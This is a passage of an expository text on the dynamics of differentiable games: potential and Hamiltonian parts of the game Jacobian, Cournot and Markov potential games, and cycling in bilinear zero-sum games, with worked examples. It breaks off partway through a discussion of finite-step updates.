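# Potential and Hamiltonian components in the dynamics of differentiable games

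## How training with several losses works and how it is split into two parts

A differentiable game is a mathematical model of several learners, called players, that train at the same time. Each player controls some of the parameters and has its own loss, a number that its training should make small. Each loss depends smoothly on all the players' parameters. The best-known example is the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. The vocabulary for these models comes partly from game theory and partly from the theory of dynamical systems, because the usual question is where the parameters go when all the players adjust them at once.

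A single learner has one loss ℓ, and gradient descent moves the parameters w in small steps against the gradient ∇ℓ, the vector of slopes of ℓ in each parameter. A sufficiently small step of size η changes the loss by about −η‖∇ℓ‖², so it lowers the loss wherever the gradient is not zero. Longer steps can overshoot. For example, if ℓ = x² and x = 1, the slope is 2, so a step of size 0.1 moves x to 0.8 and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.64. The loss therefore measures progress, and it is natural to describe low values of ℓ as the goal of training.

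With two players the gauge is gone. Each player still moves downhill on its own loss as far as its own parameters are concerned, but the other player's move shifts that loss as well. Write ∇₁ and ∇₂ for gradients in the first and second player's parameters. The first player's loss then changes at the rate

dℓ₁/dt = −‖∇₁ℓ₁‖² − ∇₂ℓ₁ · ∇₂ℓ₂.

The first term in the rate of change of a player's loss comes from the player's own movement and is never positive. The second comes from the other player's movement and can have either sign and any size, so both losses can rise together. For example, if ℓ₁ = x − 2y and ℓ₂ = y − 2x, the first player steadily lowers x and the second steadily lowers y, and both losses rise forever.

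### The simultaneous gradient and its derivatives

*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) defines a differentiable game as a set of players, each with a twice continuously differentiable loss and control over its own block of parameters. The definition drops two requirements common in classical game theory, that losses be convex and that parameters be probabilities, because the intended players are neural networks.

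The simultaneous gradient, ξ, is the vector of each player's gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters. In joint training, all players move at once along −ξ, in continuous time unless a step size is given. Because the parts of ξ come from the gradients of different losses, ξ is not necessarily the gradient of any single function.

The game Jacobian, J, is the matrix of derivatives of ξ with respect to all the parameters. Its diagonal blocks record how a player's slope changes as that player moves, and its off-diagonal blocks record how the slope changes as somebody else moves. For a single loss J is the ordinary matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), which is symmetric. In a game it need not be. Any square matrix, however, is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric one in exactly one way:

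S = ½(J + Jᵀ), A = ½(J − Jᵀ), J = S + A,

where Jᵀ, the transpose, is J with rows and columns exchanged.

### An example in two parameters

Suppose one player controls x and has loss x² + 3xy, while the other controls y and has loss y² − xy. Differentiating the first loss with respect to x and the second with respect to y gives ξ = (2x + 3y, −x + 2y). The derivatives of ξ are constant, so J, S and A are the same at every point. Multiplying each matrix by the position (x, y) gives a vector field.

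| Matrix | First row | Second row | Field at (x, y) | Field at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2, 3 | −1, 2 | (2x + 3y, −x + 2y) | (5, 1) |
| S | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | (2x + y, x + 2y) | (3, 3) |
| A | 0, 2 | −2, 0 | (2y, −2x) | (2, −2) |

The field from S is the gradient of a single function, x² + xy + y², which is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at the origin. The field from A is perpendicular to the line from the origin at every point, so following it or its negative rotates (x, y) around the origin at a fixed distance. Joint training follows the negative of the sum of the two fields. The S part moves the parameters toward the origin while the A part rotates them anticlockwise, so they spiral into the origin.

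The losses split in the same way, so the game is the sum of two simpler ones. The players' coupling terms, 3xy and −xy, have an average coefficient of 1 and differ from that average by 2 in opposite directions. The first game uses the average, so its losses are x² + xy and y² + xy, with the same coupling term for both players. The second uses the differences, so its losses are 2xy and −2xy, and whatever one player gains the other loses.

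At (1, 1), the conflict makes the y player's loss rise even though that player is moving to reduce it. The velocity there is (−5, −1). The y player's own movement lowers its loss at rate 1, but the x player's movement raises it at rate 5, so the loss rises at a net rate of 4.

S and A split J separately at each point. In a linear example such as this one, they also split ξ. In general, however, ξ is not the sum of one field whose Jacobian is symmetric everywhere and another whose Jacobian is antisymmetric everywhere, as Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*. This limit matters once losses are curved.

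### When one function lies behind ξ

If ξ is the gradient of some function φ, then J is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. Differentiating φ in x and then in y gives the same result as differentiating in y and then in x, so J must be symmetric. In the example, the derivative of the first component of ξ in y is 3, while the derivative of the second component in x is −1, so ξ is not a gradient. Trying to construct φ directly also fails. To match the first component, φ would have to be x² + 3xy plus a function of y, but then its derivative in y contains the term 3x where the second component of ξ has −x.

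Conversely, φ exists if J is symmetric everywhere and the region is simply connected, which means that any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (Zhang, Imani and colleagues, 2026) states this condition on the region, and the whole parameter space satisfies it. We can construct φ by adding up the component of ξ along a path from a fixed starting point to each other point. This works only if every path between the same two points gives the same total, or equivalently if every closed loop gives zero. The two conditions above ensure that it does. In the example, ξ contributes 1, 0, −4 and −1 on the four sides of the unit square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The total is −4, so φ would need two different values at the starting corner. A nonzero A at even one point rules out φ on any region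 around that point.

A potential game has A = 0 everywhere, and joint training in it is ordinary gradient descent on its potential, φ. A Hamiltonian game has S = 0 everywhere. The name comes from classical mechanics, where the Hamiltonian gives the total energy of a closed system and stays constant as the system moves. The corresponding quantity here is H, half the squared length of ξ. During joint training, H changes at the rate −ξᵀSξ, so it stays constant when S is zero. The parameters then move along a level set of H and cannot reach a point where H is zero unless they started at one.

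Hamiltonian games overlap with zero-sum games, in which the losses always add up to zero, but the two classes are not the same. Letcher and colleagues give an example of a zero-sum game that is not Hamiltonian. The player who controls x has loss x² + y², and the player who controls y has loss −(x² + y²). These losses sum to zero, but ξ is (2x, −2y), which is the gradient of x² − y², so the game has an exact potential.

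### Resting points

A fixed point is a setting of the parameters at which ξ = 0, so joint training leaves them unchanged. A local Nash equilibrium, an older concept from game theory, is a setting at which no player can lower its own loss by making a small change to its own parameters while the others keep theirs fixed. In the worked example, the origin is both a fixed point and a local Nash equilibrium. The first loss is x² when y = 0, and the second is y² when x = 0, so neither player can lower its loss by moving away from 0.

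Stable fixed points and Nash equilibria are not always the same. In the 2019 definition, a fixed point is stable if S has no negative eigenvalue there and J is invertible. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. A negative factor reverses the vector.) In the example, S has eigenvalues 1 and 3 and J has determinant 7, so the origin is stable. The origin is also stable for the losses x³ + xy and −xy, because S is zero and J is invertible there, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because the first player can lower its loss by moving to a slightly negative x. If both players have the loss xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can change the loss from there alone. But it is not stable, because S has an eigenvalue of −1, and both players can lower their loss by moving in opposite directions.

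Training does not necessarily converge to a point that is "stable" in this sense. Letcher and colleagues deliberately allow zero eigenvalues of S so that the origin counts as stable when the losses are xy and −xy, even though joint training in that game circles the origin without getting closer.

The standard tool for showing the stronger property, an actual return, is a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory except at fixed points. Its gradient need not be ξ. In the worked example, half the squared distance from the origin is a Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is −wᵀJw, where w is the position (x, y). The entries of A cancel in pairs in this product, so the rate equals −wᵀSw, or −(2x² + 2xy + 2y²), which is negative everywhere except at the origin. *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* uses "Lyapunov function" more loosely and calls one that strictly decreases a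 "strict Lyapunov function".

This 2025 paper restates the theorem that if a strict Lyapunov function has its minimum at a fixed point, the system converges back to that point after any small enough disturbance.

Because A drops out of this calculation, *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) attributes the decrease in distance near a fixed point entirely to S and only rotation to A. That is right at any one instant, but over time A also affects how fast the distance shrinks. In the worked example, the distance shrinks at a rate between 1 and 3, depending on the parameters' direction from the origin. Without rotation, nearly every path would end up in the slow direction and approach the origin at rate 1. The rotation keeps moving the parameters through both fast and slow directions, which makes the long-run rate 2.

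### What counts as the steepest direction

Gradient descent follows the steepest direction down, which depends on how steps in different directions are compared. A metric is the rule for measuring lengths and angles in parameter space. If a matrix G represents the metric, steepest descent on a function V follows −G⁻¹∇V, as *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) describes. With ordinary Euclidean distance, G is the identity matrix and the direction is the familiar −∇V.

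Letcher and colleagues assume the Euclidean metric and give an example where this matters. With the losses xy and 2xy, ξ is (y, 2x), which is not the gradient of any function. But gradient descent on xy produces the same dynamics if y has twice the learning rate of x. Measuring y in units √2 times as large makes J symmetric, so A becomes zero. Rotating the coordinate axes preserves the split into S and A, but stretching one axis can change it, so some of the rotation attributed to A may result from the choice of units.

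The spiral in the worked example is at most partly of that sort. An appendix to *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) describes how to take a smooth Lyapunov function and build a metric that makes the movement steepest descent on that function, except where the movement comes to rest. This cannot work for the spiral at the origin, because steepest descent under any smooth metric has a Jacobian with only real eigenvalues at a fixed point. The eigenvalues of the example's J are 2 ± i√3, and their imaginary parts make the path keep turning.

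### Where the split came from

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. Their definition was somewhat wider because it allowed each player's loss to have its own positive weight. The games with a symmetric J are those with all weights equal to 1, which they called exact potential games.

In machine learning, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) split the matrix of second derivatives and named the Hamiltonian class in their ICML paper, *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*. They called the matrix the game's Hessian and required the condition on S to hold in a neighbourhood of a stable fixed point, which made every such point a local Nash equilibrium. The 2019 journal version renamed the matrix and relaxed the condition, so stable fixed points were no longer guaranteed to be local Nash equilibria.

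They wanted an algorithm that finds stable fixed points, so they proposed symplectic gradient adjustment, which adds a multiple of Aᵀξ to ξ to counter the rotation. Gemp and Mahadevan (2018), in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities*, independently arrived at the same correction and called it Crossing-the-Curl. They compare this to a person on a merry-go-round, who circles forever by moving with the ride but reaches the centre by walking at right angles to the motion. They studied a much narrower setting, a generative adversarial network with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator, and obtained stronger convergence results there.

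### The question and four tests

Letcher and colleagues list the lack of a single objective as one of the problems with gradient methods in games, which they say leaves "no way to measure progress". They set that problem aside and work on cycling and slow convergence. This is reasonable when designing an algorithm, but it leaves open what it means for a game to lack a single objective.

There are two things to ask. One is whether a shared potential is necessary: can joint training count as the pursuit of an objective when no φ has ξ as its gradient? The other is whether it is sufficient, so that finding φ would settle the matter. The answers depend on what pursuing an objective involves, and people who use the phrase have had at least four different standards in mind. Each gives a test that one can apply to any game (the case for and against each standard is a separate matter):

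- The gradient test: ξ is the gradient of one function, under a stated metric.
- The descent test: some function falls along every path, except at fixed points.
- The recovery test: after a disturbance, the process returns to where it was heading.
- The average test: the average of the parameters over time reaches an equilibrium, even if the parameters themselves keep moving.

The worked example fails the gradient test under the Euclidean metric because 3 does not equal −1. It passes the descent test with the squared distance from the origin. It also passes the recovery and average tests because every path spirals back in.

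The losses x − 2y and y − 2x give nearly the reverse result. Here ξ is (1, 1), the gradient of x + y, so the gradient and descent tests both succeed. But x + y has no minimum and the game has no fixed point. A disturbance shifts the path permanently, the time average diverges, and both players' losses rise throughout.

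## Players with a common incentive: exact potential games

Cournot competition, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce, is a good first example because its potential is easy to write down and means almost nothing to the firms. Two firms produce quantities q₁ and q₂ of the same good, which sells at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂. Production costs nothing, so firm i earns qᵢ(12 − q₁ − q₂). Since players minimise by convention, each firm's loss is minus its profit. Joint training then adjusts each quantity by gradient ascent on its own firm's profit.

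The slopes are 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ for the first firm and 12 − q₁ − 2q₂ for the second. They are also the two partial derivatives of a single function,

P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

So joint training is gradient ascent on P, and the potential φ is −P. The game Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the same as S in the earlier two-parameter example. A is zero, so it does not turn the path, and two firms that start at (3, 3) move straight toward (4, 4), where both slopes are zero. A step of size 0.1 takes them to (3.3, 3.3), and each further step removes 30% of the remaining distance. With steps longer than 2/3, they would overshoot by more each time.

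At (4, 4), neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output, because a firm that produces q against a rival producing 4 earns q(8 − q), which is highest at q = 4. The game passes all four tests set out earlier.

### What the firms are climbing

Suppose the firms go from (3, 3) to (4, 4) one at a time, the first firm moving first.

| Quantities | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Total profit | P |
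|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 18 | 18 | 36 | 45 |
| (4, 3) | 20 | 15 | 35 | 47 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 16 | 32 | 48 |

The first firm gains 2 by producing more and costs its rival 3. The second firm then makes a move that gains it 1 and costs the first firm 4. P rises by 2 and then by 1, because each move changes P only by the moving firm's own gain. Total profit also includes the other firm's losses, so it falls by 4.

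Algebra gives the same result. P equals total profit plus q₁q₂, and the first firm's profit equals P − (12q₂ − q₂²). The subtracted part depends only on the rival's quantity, so it does not affect the first firm's gradient. Every loss in an exact potential game has this form, the potential plus a term that depends only on the other players (a "dummy term"). Dummy terms can be arbitrarily large without changing the path of training. If both firms were paid P instead of their profits, they would still move from (3, 3) to (4, 4) along the same path, but their payoffs would rise throughout, whereas their real profits fall. An observer therefore could not tell from the quantities alone which payoffs the firms were receiving.

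Starting at (3, 3) makes the contrast sharp because the firms would choose that point as a cartel, since a total output of 6 gives the highest total profit. From (1, 1), total profit rises from 20 to 36 before falling. In Cournot's model more generally, the equilibrium is also not what a cartel would choose. University of Toronto's *Cournot's duopoly model*, a teaching text, draws the curves along which each firm earns its equilibrium profit. As long as the curves are smooth, they enclose a lens-shaped set of quantities at which both firms would earn more.

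P also does not measure the combined gain to firms and buyers. Buyers gain the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, which here equals half the square of total output. Adding this to the firms' total profit gives 54 at (3, 3) and 64 at (4, 4), so buyers gain more than the firms lose when output rises from the first point to the second. The sum keeps rising until total output reaches 12 and the price reaches zero, whereas P is highest at a total output of 8.

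In the introduction to *Potential Games* (1996), Monderer and Shapley write down this function for linear demand and ask what the firms are jointly trying to maximise. They say that they have no answer, but that having a potential still makes the game easier to analyse. The table suggests that P is a running total of what the movers gained from their own moves. This is a limited answer, because it explains why P rises but doesn't give any firm a reason to care about it.

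### The definition and the closed-path test

Monderer and Shapley define an exact potential as a function P such that, whenever one player changes their choice while the others keep theirs, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as P does. Because this definition doesn't use gradients, it also covers games with finitely many choices, which come up later with mixed strategies. P is unique up to an added constant.

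We can test for a potential without guessing its formula. The players move one at a time around a closed path, and at each move we record the change in the moving player's own payoff. A potential exists if and only if these changes sum to zero on every such path. Monderer and Shapley prove that checking four-move loops is enough, where two players take turns moving away and then back. In the Cournot game, the loop (3, 3), (4, 3), (4, 4), (3, 4), (3, 3) gives changes of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which sum to zero.

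The earlier loop around the unit square, which gave −4, was the same test, because each side contributes the change in the mover's own loss. The movers' reductions in their own losses add up to 4 on every circuit. No function of position can match these changes, because it returns to its starting value at the end of each circuit.

For smooth payoffs, shrinking the loop to a point turns the test into the condition that J is symmetric.

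### Potentials with weights

Monderer and Shapley allow weighted potentials, where a player's own switch changes its loss by a fixed positive multiple of the change in the potential. This multiple, the player's weight, can differ between players. The losses xy and 2xy, used earlier to show the effect of learning rates, have the weighted potential xy, with weights 1 and 2. If the players go round the unit square from the origin, with x moving first, the loss of the player who moves changes by 0, 2, −1 and 0 in turn. These changes add up to 1, but they add up to zero if we divide the second player's changes by its weight of 2.

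Rescaling the learning rates turns joint training into gradient descent on this potential, but joint training lowers the potential even without rescaling. The gradient of αxy is α(y, x), and its inner product with ξ is α(2x² + y²), which is positive everywhere except at the origin if α is positive. (Letcher and colleagues print the coefficients the other way round.) Letcher et al. remark that such indirect descent often arises in neural networks, when adaptive learning rates rescale the steps of individual parameters.

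In this example, A is nonzero, with off-diagonal entries of −½ and ½. The plain form of their algorithm, symplectic gradient adjustment, would therefore correct for a rotation that a change of learning rate removes. They show that the correction is zero if the parameters are given consistent physical units, as in mechanics.

Weights cannot turn every game into a potential game. If two players have one parameter each and coupling terms axy and bxy, suitable weights exist only if a and b have the same sign or are both zero. No weights work for the coefficients 3 and −1 in the earlier example, or for the losses xy and −xy, because the signs are opposite. With three or more players, the weight ratios required for each pair must also be consistent.

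Monderer and Shapley define a still weaker notion, the ordinal potential, which only has to rise whenever a player's own switch raises its payoff. For positive quantities, q₁q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂) is an ordinal potential of the Cournot game, because it equals the first firm's profit times q₂ and also the second firm's profit times q₁. Joint training raises this function at the rate q₂g₁² + q₁g₂², where g₁ and g₂ are the slopes of the two profits. It therefore passes the descent test with the sign reversed, although its gradient generally points in a different direction from the firms' movement. Training in the Cournot game thus improves at least two quite different functions, and only the requirement that the gradient match the firms' movement exactly singles out P.

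### An equilibrium that training leaves

In the Cournot game, the only Nash equilibrium is also the highest point of P. Not every potential game has this property. In the earlier game where both players have the loss xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium but not a stable fixed point, because the shared potential has a saddle there, curving upward along x = y and downward along x = −y.

Joint training follows dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = −x. The sum x + y shrinks as e⁻ᵗ, while the difference x − y grows as eᵗ. Two players that start at (0.11, 0.09) first approach the origin, then move away from it, and by time 5 are near (1.48, −1.48) with a loss of about −2.2. The players converge to the equilibrium only if they start exactly on the line x = y, and any small disturbance off that line eventually drives them away.

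Joint training can leave a Nash equilibrium even when the shared loss has a minimum, which xy does not. Adding (x⁴ + y⁴)/4 to both losses creates two minima, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each with a loss of −½. The origin is still a Nash equilibrium, and it is now strict because either player would raise its loss by moving alone. But joint training leaves the origin and settles at one of the minima, depending on where it starts.

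A local minimum of the potential is a local Nash equilibrium, because a player's own moves change its loss exactly as they change φ. The converse fails, as these examples show. Letcher and colleagues take this as a reason not to aim for local Nash equilibria, since an algorithm that reliably found them would stop at the saddle. They rely on the result that ordinary gradient descent, from a random start, almost never ends at a saddle with a downward direction. This result applies directly to potential games because joint training is gradient descent on φ.

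### Markov potential games

Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, adds the difficulty that an agent's actions change the situation everybody faces next. A Markov game describes this with a set of states. In each state, every agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and the actions determine the probabilities of the next state. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's value is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

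Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, carry Monderer and Shapley's definition over to values. For each starting state there must be a function of all the policies which changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. (Several earlier papers used the same name for narrower classes.)

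Having a potential game in every state is neither necessary nor sufficient for a Markov game to be a potential game. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, agent A receives 2 in the first state and nothing in the second, and agent B the reverse, whatever they do. Each state is trivially a potential game because its rewards are constant. Play stays in the current state if the two agents' actions match and moves to the other state if they differ. In the first state A wants to match and B wants to differ, so whatever fixed actions they choose, one of them gains by switching. Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has a Nash equilibrium in deterministic policies. This game has no such equilibrium, so it is not a Markov potential game.

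Their converse example contains a state in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. The game then moves to a second state, where each agent receives the reward that the other received in the first, scaled up to cancel the discount. Both agents therefore receive the same total discounted reward over the two steps, so the whole game has a potential.

A Markov game in which every state is a potential game has an exact potential if it meets either of two further conditions. The simpler condition is that the agents' actions do not affect the transitions. The other lets actions affect transitions but restricts how the dummy terms may vary, and it holds, for example, when all agents receive the same reward. Some games that look cooperative satisfy neither condition. Leonardos and colleagues describe one in which two agents both want to coordinate, and a failure to do so moves them permanently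 to another state. Each agent's policy affects how long the pair stays in the first state, so it multiplies the dummy term that was supposed to depend only on the other agent. They show that the usual construction does not produce an exact potential for this game, though they note that an ordinal potential exists.

The class is also narrow in control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, reports a finding by Hosseinirad and colleagues that requiring an exact potential can be restrictive when every player responds to the full state. More games have an exact potential when the players' dynamics and information are separate.

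### What convergence results there are

As in the Cournot game, when the potential exists and each agent follows the gradient of its own value, the agents together perform gradient ascent on the potential. Leonardos and colleagues prove that this remains true when the parameters are probabilities and each update has to be projected back onto the set of valid probabilities.

They also need to know that a place where the potential is nearly flat is nearly an equilibrium. For general losses this is false, because a player may be sitting at a maximum of its own loss. Here it holds because, once the other policies are fixed, an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and in such problems a policy from which no small change helps is already optimal. (The agents must adjust the action probabilities directly, so the proof does not cover policies computed by a neural network.)

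The theorem guarantees that, within a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², the agents reach a policy from which nobody could gain more than ε by deviating. Halving ε thus takes four times as many updates. If the agents estimate their gradients from sampled play, the bound becomes proportional to 1/ε⁶, and halving ε takes 64 times as many. Both bounds apply to some policy reached along the way, not necessarily the last one.

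The guaranteed equilibrium may be a poor one. Different equilibria can give an agent different values, and ascent may not reach the potential's maximum. Leonardos and colleagues leave open whether most starting points lead to deterministic equilibria and how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best joint outcome. In the Cournot game, the firms together earn 32 at equilibrium, although they could earn 36.

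In the experiment, eight agents choose among four facilities. Each agent prefers to share a facility with others, but if more than four choose the same one, all the agents move to a state with much lower rewards. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best facilities, and to spread out when they needed to escape the bad state. These runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, far larger than the theorem's figure for this setting, which is about 0.00000001. At 0.001, however, the runs did not converge consistently.

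Later work has mostly reduced what the agents need to know and improved the convergence rates. According to Etesami's review, Fox and colleagues proved that the policies themselves converge in the long run under natural policy gradient, a variant that measures steps by their effect on the action probabilities. Sun and colleagues improved the rate to 1/ε when each agent's best action is better than the alternatives by a clear margin. Cheng and colleagues extended the 1/ε² result to undiscounted average rewards. Maheshwari and colleagues showed that agents can converge while seeing only the state and their own payoffs, but did not bound how long this takes.

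Two papers from 2026 use approximate potentials. When one agent changes its strategy, the change in an α-potential may differ from the change in that agent's own value by up to α. For example, suppose two players have losses x² + 1.1xy and y² + 0.9xy, with both parameters between 0 and 1. This game has no exact potential, but changes in x² + xy + y² match each player's own changes in loss to within 0.1. If the parameters range from 0 to 2 instead, the error can reach 0.4. The error comes from the difference between the two coupling terms, which A records. Guo and colleagues, whose work Etesami also reviews, use the same kind of asymmetry in second derivatives to bound α for a broad class of dynamic games.

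*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies agents that cannot see the full state and whose individual dynamics do not interact. It replaces the hidden state with a window of recent observations. According to Etesami's summary, the resulting game is nearly a potential game, and the agents can learn an approximate equilibrium without communicating, with complexity that grows somewhat faster than polynomially.

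Etesami's theorem concerns agents that see the state and their own costs, with one sample per step, no resets, and no periods in which the other agents hold their policies fixed. With high probability, the average amount that an agent could gain by deviating over T steps is of order T^(−2/15), up to logarithmic factors, plus several fixed terms. This rate is slow, since halving the T^(−2/15) term takes about 180 times as many steps. If the agents can hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the rate improves to T^(−1/4), and halving that term takes 16 times as many steps.

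More training does not shrink the fixed terms, which come from α, from bias in the agents' estimates, and from how strongly one agent's action affects the next state. The last of these can remain even in a game with an exact potential. The bound therefore guarantees that these agents get near an equilibrium when all three are small, but not that they reach one.

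## Two players with exactly opposed bilinear losses

Two players who share the loss xy almost always end up moving away from the saddle at the origin, and both gain by it. The game is completely different when one player controls x and has loss xy while the other controls y and has loss −xy, so that whatever one gains, the other loses. These losses are bilinear, meaning they are linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed. The origin is the only fixed point. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because if one player's parameter is 0, both losses are 0 whatever the other player does.

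### Circular orbits

The simultaneous gradient is ξ = (y, −x), so joint training follows dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. The velocity is always perpendicular to the line from the origin, so the parameters go round a circle. From a starting point (x₀, y₀),

x(t) = x₀ cos t − y₀ sin t, y(t) = x₀ sin t + y₀ cos t,

and each circuit takes 2π units of time.

Suppose the players start at (1, 0). The first player's slope is y, which is 0, so x does not move at first. Because x is positive, the second player can lower −xy by raising y. Once y is positive, the first player can lower xy by reducing x, and x eventually falls below zero. The second player can then lower −xy by reducing y, and the players continue round the circle. The first player's loss along this path is ½ sin 2t, so it rises to ½ and falls to −½ twice in every circuit.

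The game Jacobian J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Adding its transpose gives zero, so its symmetric part S is zero and J equals its antisymmetric part A. The quantity H = ½(x² + y²) is conserved because its rate of change is x(−y) + y(x) = 0.

Letcher and colleagues prove the conservation law for every Hamiltonian game in three steps:

1. In any game ∇H = Jᵀξ, and here J = A, so ∇H = Aᵀξ.
2. During joint training, H therefore changes at the rate −ξᵀ∇H = −ξᵀAᵀξ.
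3. A number equals its own transpose, so ξᵀAᵀξ = ξᵀAξ. Since A = −Aᵀ, this number also equals its own negative, so it is zero.

The conservation law fixes the path completely when there are two parameters, but only confines it to a surface when there are more. For example, suppose the first player controls x₁ and x₂ and has loss x₁y₁ + √2x₂y₂, while the second controls y₁ and y₂ and has the negative of that loss. The pair (x₁, y₁) goes round one circle, and the pair (x₂, y₂) goes round another √2 times as fast. If both pairs are moving, the four parameters come arbitrarily close to their starting values but never return to them exactly. Letcher and colleagues show that a change of coordinates separates any two exactly opposed bilinear losses into pairs of this kind.

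The circle also depends on equal learning rates. If the second player learns twice as fast, the orbit becomes an ellipse on which 2x² + y² is constant. The players still cycle, but S is no longer zero and H is no longer constant. Unequal learning rates can thus hide a conserved quantity, just as they can hide a potential.

### Hamiltonian games and zero-sum games

If two players have losses xᵀPy and xᵀQy, where P and Q are matrices and the parameters x and y are unconstrained, the off-diagonal blocks of S are ½(P + Q) and its transpose. S is zero exactly when Q = −P, so a game in this family is Hamiltonian exactly when it is zero-sum.

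Letcher and colleagues separate the two classes with the losses

ℓ₁ = x(y − b), ℓ₂ = −(x − a)y,

where a and b are constants. Here ξ is (y − b, a − x), so J has the same entries as before and S is zero. The players circle the point (a, b), and their losses sum to ay − bx. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the losses at (2, 2) are 2 and 0, and at (2, 0) they are −2 and 0. The sum therefore isn't even constant along an orbit.

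But the difference is only in dummy terms. Adding −ay to the first loss and bx to the second changes neither player's gradient, and the losses then sum to zero. Dummy terms can make any Hamiltonian game with at least two players zero-sum in this way, because such games have linear dynamics (a later section gives the proof). Since dummy terms don't affect how the players move, they can change whether a game is zero-sum but not whether it is Hamiltonian.

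Zero-sum games are a much larger class. As Letcher and colleagues point out, any game becomes zero-sum if we add a player whose loss is minus the sum of the other players' losses. For example, we could add to the Cournot game a player that makes no choices and whose loss equals the firms' total profit. The losses would then sum to zero, but the firms would still climb the same potential.

### What the orbit achieves on average

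The players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, but their average position over time converges to it. Because dx/dt = −y, the average of y up to time T is (x(0) − x(T))/T. The numerator never exceeds the diameter of the circle, so the average shrinks toward zero as T grows. The same argument applies to x. On a circle of radius 1, the average position at time 100 is at most 0.02 from the origin.

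The players also do well by a standard called regret. A player's average regret is its average loss minus the average loss that it would have had by making one fixed choice throughout, with the other player's moves unchanged. The usual comparison is with the best fixed choice in hindsight. In this game there may be no best choice, because if the average of y is even slightly positive, a lower x would always have been better. We can instead compare the first player with any particular fixed choice u. Its average regret is the average of (x − u)y, and substituting y = −dx/dt gives

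[(x(0) − u)² − (x(T) − u)²] / 2T ≤ (x(0) − u)² / 2T.

If x starts at 1 and u is −1, the bound is 2/T, or 0.02 after 100 units of time. The calculation doesn't depend on how y moves, so the bound holds for the first player against any opponent.

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove a similar bound for a broad family of learning rules called follow-the-regularized-leader. A player using such a rule adds up what each of its choices would have earned so far, and plays the choice with the highest total after subtracting a penalty. Gradient descent corresponds to a quadratic penalty. In continuous time, a player's average regret after time t is at most the difference between the penalty's highest and lowest values, divided by t. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) gives the same bound for total regret and notes that no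 rule can guarantee less than a constant total.

These results describe the players' average position, not any state they reach. After 100 complete circuits, the average is exactly the origin, but the players are back where they started and moving as fast as before. They never reach the average parameters unless someone computes the average and installs it. Low regret also does not show that play is converging, because average regret tends to zero both for players who stay at the origin and for players who circle it forever. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note more generally that systems that converge, cycle or behave chaotically can have equally strong regret guarantees.

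The result for the average position also relies on the losses being bilinear. The average of ξ tends to zero whenever the parameters stay bounded. Bilinear losses make ξ linear, so its average equals its value at the average position. If ξ is nonlinear, the two can differ, and the average position need not be an equilibrium.

### Networks of opposed players

Suppose three players control x, y and z and have losses x(y − z), y(z − x) and z(x − y). Each pair of players has opposed loss terms, as in the game with losses xy and −xy. J again equals its antisymmetric part A, so H is constant. Because x + y + z and x² + y² + z² are also constant, the parameters move in a circle around the line x = y = z. Every point on this line is a Nash equilibrium, and the average position tends to the one nearest the starting point, which is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for a start at (1, 0, 0).

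Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, prove a conservation law for networks of any size and shape. Each agent chooses probabilities for a finite set of actions and uses the same probabilities against all its neighbours, and the payoffs across the network sum to zero. If every agent uses a continuous-time version of follow-the-regularized-leader, possibly with different regularization penalties, the dynamics conserve an energy that is a function of the agents' accumulated payoffs.

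They also prove that if such a network has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, adaptive agents that start elsewhere always stay at least some fixed distance away from it, so they never settle there. The distance measure depends on the penalties.

Games without conflict can also have conserved quantities. Bailey and Piliouras's theorem for two agents covers games in which both receive the same payoff. In the earlier game where both players have the loss xy, for example, x² − y² stays constant, so the game has both an exact potential and a conserved quantity. The level sets of x² − y² are hyperbolas, which extend to infinity, whereas those of x² + y², the quantity conserved in the opposed game, are circles. The players in the opposed game keep circling because these level sets are closed curves with no fixed point on them.

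### Finite steps

A computer has to train in steps, and for this game even small steps change the outcome. In a simultaneous update with step size η, both players use the old position, so x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The cross terms cancel when we square and add:

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

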